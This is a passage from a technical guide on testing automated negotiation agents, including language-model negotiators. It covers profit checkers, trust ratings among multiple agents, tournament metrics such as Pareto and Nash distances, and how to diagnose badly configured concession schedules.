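
Structured messages brought full agreement, but free conversation was already close. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failures of Llama 3.1 8B in free conversation and found that two were real agreements their software had missed, so the true agreement rate was about 97 per cent. The checker made results more consistent but not much better, since a legal offer can still be a poor one. Even with the checker, Llama 3.1 8B did little better than an even split on a problem where the best trade is obvious from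 the weights.

The last rule on the list also fits badly with ordinary bargaining. Read literally, it would stop an agent that follows a linear or geometric schedule at its third offer, because each offer is worse for the agent than the one before. The checker would also need the sender's weights, so in practice each owner would have to run its own.

An owner's checker could make better use of the weights by computing the utility of every offer the model tries to send or accept and blocking any below the reservation value. Liang and Xu recommend this kind of automatic profit check for weaker models, and it would have caught the loss-making contracts in their experiment. A stricter version could use the current aspiration level as the limit, so that the model chooses the offer and the schedule limits how much it gives away.

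### Language models in groups

Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a task in which three agents had to divide five jobs with different private costs, and all agree on exactly the same assignment within six rounds. Only 1 of 24 runs succeeded, and it reached 52.2 per cent of the best result. This result provides little evidence about checkers, because the researchers ran out of computing quota before they could test the structured and checked versions. They also found that the prompt for the condition meant as free conversation had mistakenly included the strict message format.

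Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, published a better test in October. Five agents negotiated a project with five issues and four options for each, so there were 1,024 possible deals. In each round one agent proposed a complete deal and the others voted, and four of the five had to be in favour. One agent secretly wanted no deal at all. The other four always had at least one deal that was good enough for all of them, and they could pass it without the saboteur. They had 15 rounds, and the same five agents played 20 different games in a row. The table covers 200 games for each model, with the same model in all five roles:

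| Model | Games with a deal | Deals that someone accepted below its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |

The model with the highest agreement rate also made the most bad deals. Checking proposals against each agent's reservation value would have blocked two thirds of the agreements GPT-5.4 Mini reached without reasoning. Such a check prevents losses, but it wouldn't help Gemini or Grok with reasoning, which often rejected acceptable proposals. Two of the four honest agents had instructions to bargain hard, and they voted against 72 per cent (Gemini) and 81 per cent (Grok) of the proposals that met their own limits.

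Sarker and colleagues then had the agents rate how much they trusted each other after every game and carry the ratings into the next game. By the fifth game, the agents ranked the saboteur last in 82.5 to 100 per cent of the ratings. But agents that were only given their ratings did not reach significantly more deals than agents without any.

With instructions on how to use the ratings, Grok's agreement rate rose from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent in a second set of games, which had only one hard bargainer. It was 49.0 per cent when the same instructions came with a neutral rating for everyone, so the ratings mattered as well as the instructions. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok did but gained less, at most 16 points.

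One of the three rating methods divided the work as the freight system did. The model only counted the good and bad behaviour it had seen from each agent, and a formula turned the counts into a rating. This was the only method that identified the saboteur at least 89 per cent of the time in every condition with the two hard bargainers, though it was not the most accurate method for either model. With instructions, Grok reached as many deals using this method as it did using ratings it worked out by itself.

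## Testing whether the agent negotiates well

An owner cannot judge an agent by one negotiation, because a poor deal can come from a bad schedule, a stubborn opponent or a narrow bargaining zone. The usual test is to simulate hundreds of negotiations against other programs. The tester knows both sides' utility functions and can compute things that neither agent can, such as whether a deal was possible.

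### What to measure

The most useful single measure is the mean utility over all negotiations, counting each failure at the reservation value. Suppose the school tests two agents in 100 negotiations each, all with a bargaining zone and a limit of ten rounds. Its quote from the other dealer is still worth 0.35.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 98 | 80 |
| Average round of agreement | 4 | 8 |
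| Mean utility of the deals | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mean utility, failures counted as 0.35 | 0.497 | 0.630 |
| Mean gain over the quote | 0.147 | 0.280 |

Agent A makes more deals and makes them sooner, but B gains almost twice as much for the school. A gets its high agreement rate by conceding more than it needs to. A would be the better choice only if each failure cost the school about 1,770 euros on top of having to take the quote. Counting failures as 0 would narrow the gap to 0.49 against 0.56, but this understates B's advantage because the school still has the quote when B fails.

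The mean utility of the deals alone has the opposite flaw, because an agent that makes a single deal in 100 negotiations, at a utility of 1.00, gets a perfect score.

Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020), in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, ran 17 agents through 38,080 negotiations with a 60-second limit, and a failure was worth 0. These are seven of the agents:

| Agent | Agreement rate | Own utility | Other side's utility | Distance from Pareto frontier | Distance from Nash point |
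|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomCounterOfferParty | 100% | 0.440 | 0.957 | 0.045 | 0.415 |
| Hardliner | 49.6% | 0.496 | 0.240 | 0.507 | 0.754 |
| Linear | 96.4% | 0.600 | 0.831 | 0.046 | 0.350 |
| Boulware | 96.8% | 0.662 | 0.786 | 0.043 | 0.319 |
| RandomDance | 99.8% | 0.737 | 0.716 | 0.024 | 0.344 |
| SimpleAgent | 80.1% | 0.756 | 0.437 | 0.212 | 0.470 |
| Their own agent | 92.2% | 0.795 | 0.566 | 0.087 | 0.407 |

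The only agent that always reached a deal had the lowest utility of all 17. SimpleAgent failed to reach a deal in a fifth of its negotiations, but its utility was still 0.156 higher than the linear agent's.

The distance from the Pareto frontier measures how much value the two sides left unclaimed, but not how they divided the rest. The frontier includes the deals that give one side everything, so RandomCounterOfferParty stayed close to it while giving nearly everything away. Failed negotiations also distort the average. The Hardliner's utility equals its agreement rate, so it got its best outcome in every deal it made. Those deals are on or very near the frontier, so nearly all of its distance of 0.507 must come from the failures. A tester should compute this measure for completed deals only.

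The last column measures fairness. The Nash point is the deal with the largest product of gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky point is the deal on the frontier at which each side gets the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. If two agents divide 100 euros and the second can use no more than 40, the Nash point gives them 60 and 40, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky point gives them about 71 and 29.

The distance from either point doesn't show whether an agent was too generous or too demanding. RandomCounterOfferParty and the winning agent were almost equally far from the Nash point, at 0.415 and 0.407, but RandomCounterOfferParty was mostly too generous and the winning agent mostly was not. Fairness matters to someone who runs a marketplace for both sides, but for the agent's owner it is mainly a clue to whether the agent concedes too much.

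The number of rounds matters if delay is expensive or the deadline is near. An average can be misleading here too, since an average of seven rounds out of ten may include many deals made in the tenth. The tester should count those last-round deals separately.

### Designing the test

In a round-robin tournament, every agent meets every other agent in every scenario. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes how the 2011 ANAC competition did this. Eighteen teams each submitted an agent and a scenario. Each pair of agents played each scenario twice, swapping utility functions in between, for a total of 5,508 negotiations. The organisers ran the whole set three times.

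Having the agents swap sides matters because one side of a scenario is often easier to play. A school that already has a good quote will usually get a better deal than a school without one, whichever agent bargains for it. The tester should also vary who moves first.

Self-play is a separate test in which an agent negotiates with a copy of itself. Two copies of a tough agent may never agree, which matters because a company whose software becomes popular will meet copies of it in negotiations.

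The tester should also vary the deadline and the width of the zone. If every zone is wide, two fixed-fraction agents could reach agreement every time, and the test would miss their failures in narrow zones. A reasonable grid is 5, 10 and 20 rounds, with zone widths of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Some scenarios should have no zone, and the tester should report their agreement rate separately because the correct rate is zero.

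Two very simple opponents are worth adding, one that never concedes and one that concedes linearly. Baarslag and colleagues used them to measure each agent's concession rate, which is

(1 − lowest utility the agent asked for) / (1 − utility to the agent of the other side's favourite offer)

A concession rate of 0 means that the agent conceded nothing, and 1 means that it gave in completely. The Boulware, linear and Conceder schedules all had a rate of 1.00 against the opponent that never conceded, since all three concede according to the time elapsed. Against the linear opponent, the agents that conceded less got more utility. The concession rate explained 86 per cent of the variation in utility against that opponent, but only 20 per cent against the one that never conceded.

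### How many negotiations are enough

The standard error of an agreement rate p over n negotiations is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80 deals in 100 negotiations, that is 4 percentage points. Distinguishing a true rate of 65 per cent from one of 68 per cent takes about 2,000 negotiations per agent.

Small differences in rank often don't reflect real differences in performance. When Baarslag and colleagues repeated the 2011 final 30 times, the agents in fourth to seventh place had mean utilities between 0.678 and 0.681, and the agent that had originally come fourth dropped to sixth.

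Repeating the same scenarios measures only the randomness in the agents and the computers, not how an agent would do in other scenarios or against other opponents. In the 2011 qualifying round, the agent Gahboninho outscored HardHeaded by 0.756 to 0.708. In the final, which had fewer agents and different scenarios, HardHeaded won by 0.749 to 0.740. The teams had two weeks between the rounds to modify their agents, so the scenarios and opponents may not explain the whole reversal. But the reversal is much larger than the error bars in the final, which were under 0.004 either way.

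An agent also needs testing on opponents and scenarios that its designer did not use for tuning. Renting and colleagues used a search program to choose their agent's settings on 20 opponents and 56 scenarios, then tested the agent on 16 other opponents and 28 other scenarios. The agent's advantage over their hand-tuned version was 6.0 per cent in the tuning scenarios and 4.2 per cent in the new ones.

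The program could set the shape parameter, the counterpart of β, anywhere from 0 to 2, and in all six runs it chose a value below 0.005. An agent with such a low value concedes almost nothing until the final moment. That may work when programs exchange offers continuously for a minute, but an owner with a limit of ten rounds should repeat the search with that limit instead of copying these settings.

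### Which strategy would a player switch to?

A tournament average gives every opponent the same weight, including weak agents that few people would keep using. The tester can instead use empirical game analysis to find a stable choice of agents. The tester has every pair of agents negotiate, including each agent against itself, and puts the average scores in a table. A pair is an empirical Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching to another agent in the table.

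The following scores are from de Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*. They pit MiCRO, the strategy that makes one new offer for each new offer it receives, against the top three agents of the 2018 competition. Each number is the score of the agent in the row:

| | Against MiCRO | Against Beta One | Against AgreeableAgent | Against Meng Wan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | **0.745** | 0.685 | **0.583** | 0.65 |
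| Beta One | 0.686 | **0.708** | 0.532 | **0.69** |
| AgreeableAgent | 0.56 | 0.621 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Meng Wan | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The best reply to each opponent is the strategy with the highest number in that opponent's column. The best reply to MiCRO is MiCRO, so two players using it have no reason to switch. The same is true of Beta One, but two MiCRO players get 0.745 each, while two Beta One players get only 0.708.

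HardHeaded won the 2011 final, but it relied on other agents to give way. In the Energy scenario, where the two sides' interests were strongly opposed, two copies of HardHeaded never reached a deal. With eight players free to choose among the eight finalists, the only equilibrium for that scenario had seven players using Gahboninho and one using HardHeaded. The HardHeaded player scored highest, but any of the others would have scored lower by switching to the tournament winner.

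Over all eight scenarios, the only line-up in equilibrium had seven players using Gahboninho and one using a tit-for-tat agent. Players who kept switching to their best reply would reach it from 37 per cent of the possible line-ups. From the rest, they would cycle without settling, and HardHeaded had the highest score throughout that cycle. So the analysis doesn't always identify a single best agent, and its results apply only to the strategies in the table.

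### MiCRO against the competition winners

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that MiCRO came 9th of 19 in the 2022 competition, and that a later analysis found it formed the best empirical equilibrium of all the agents submitted. It came second of 15 in 2023. According to *MiCRO Agent 2022* (de Jonge, 2022), other agents can hardly exploit MiCRO, but MiCRO cannot exploit weak opponents either. Agents that exploit soft opponents finish higher in a field with many of them.

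The 2022 experiments matched MiCRO with the strongest agents of four competitions, with three minutes per negotiation and enough repeats to keep every standard error below 0.01:

| Opponents | Scenarios | MiCRO, with self-play | Best rival, with self-play | MiCRO, without | Best rival, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 of 2012 | 9 | 0.689 | 0.66 | 0.663 | 0.66 |
| Top 3 of 2013 | 18 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
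| Top 3 of 2018 | 18 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| Top 3 of 2019 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Much of the lead comes from self-play. Without it, MiCRO ties with the best rival from 2012 and 2019 and is only slightly ahead in the other two years. The 2018 and 2019 agents also played a somewhat different game from the one they were designed for, since the 2018 competition used three-party negotiations and the 2019 agents knew only part of their own preferences. Still, the result is striking for a strategy that models nothing and needs only a ranking of the offers, not their utilities.

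### Why the standard scenarios are too easy

De Jonge concluded that the scenarios are at fault. As two MiCRO agents work down their lists, they reach a first round in which some offer is acceptable to both. The lowest utilities they would accept in that round are the scenario's balance values. An opponent that behaves consistently cannot push MiCRO below its balance value. In 29 of the 35 scenarios from the 2012 and 2013 competitions, both balance values were within 0.1 of the Nash point, and in 20 they were within 0.05. MiCRO therefore stops conceding at about the right place without knowing anything about its opponent.

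The reason is that a Pareto-optimal offer's utilities are exactly the balance values if both sides have the same number of offers at least as good as it. This is true of the laptop negotiation, where the offer worth 0.65 to each side is among the best nine for both the school and the dealer. That offer is also the Nash point if failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to both. Once the school has its quote worth 0.35, the Nash point moves to 0.80 for the school and 0.50 for the dealer, but two MiCRO agents still settle at 0.65 each. De Jonge set all reservation values to 0 when he compared the balance values with the Nash points.

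A lopsided zone of agreement can keep two MiCRO agents from reaching a deal, just as it can with two agents that copy each other's concessions. The agent with the higher reservation value runs out of new offers first, and the other then stops conceding too.

Test scenarios should therefore include unequal reservation values, preferences without this symmetry, and strongly opposed interests. In six of the eight scenarios in the 2011 final, the worst agent scored at least 80 per cent as much as the best. The other two, which separated the agents more, had the strongest opposition. Baarslag and colleagues note that most teams had submitted small, cooperative scenarios. Tests should also include short deadlines, because three minutes is long enough for two MiCRO agents to agree even in a scenario with 390,625 possible offers.

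De Jonge recommends the competition's 2014 scenarios, in which issues interact, or the board game Diplomacy. Anyone who still uses the older scenarios should at least include MiCRO as a comparison. De Jonge argues that success in the older scenarios is weak evidence for opponent models, though he does not claim the models are useless. He intends MiCRO as a benchmark, not as an agent for real negotiations.

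### From symptom to setting

To trace a bad result to its cause, the tester needs a log of every offer, the agent's aspiration level in each round, and both reservation values. Even well-configured agents that concede linearly agree late when the zone of agreement is narrow, so last-round deals indicate a problem only if they also occur when the zone is wide.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Setting to change |
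|---|---|---|
| Deals only in the last round, even in wide zones | The schedule concedes too late | Raise β, or use equal or shrinking steps; reach the target one round before the deadline |
| No deals when the zone is narrow | A fixed-fraction schedule never reaches its target, or the target is too far above the reservation value | Scale the schedule to the deadline; lower the target; on the final turn, accept anything above the reservation value |
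| Deals at the reservation value | The schedule ends there and the other side waits for it, or the other side has a later deadline | Set a target above the reservation value; concede later; say when the talks must end |
| Deals off the Pareto frontier | The agent settles issues one at a time, misjudges the other side's weights, or agrees before it has tried other packages | Send complete packages; among offers that meet the aspiration level, pick the one with the highest estimated utility for the other side; concede more slowly at first |
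| Deals below the reservation value | The agent misapplies its weights or accepts anything near the deadline | Compute the utility of every offer in code and block those below the limit |
| Good scores against other agents, but no deals in self-play | The agent depends on the other side giving way | Lower the target, or concede more when the other side has stopped moving and time is short |
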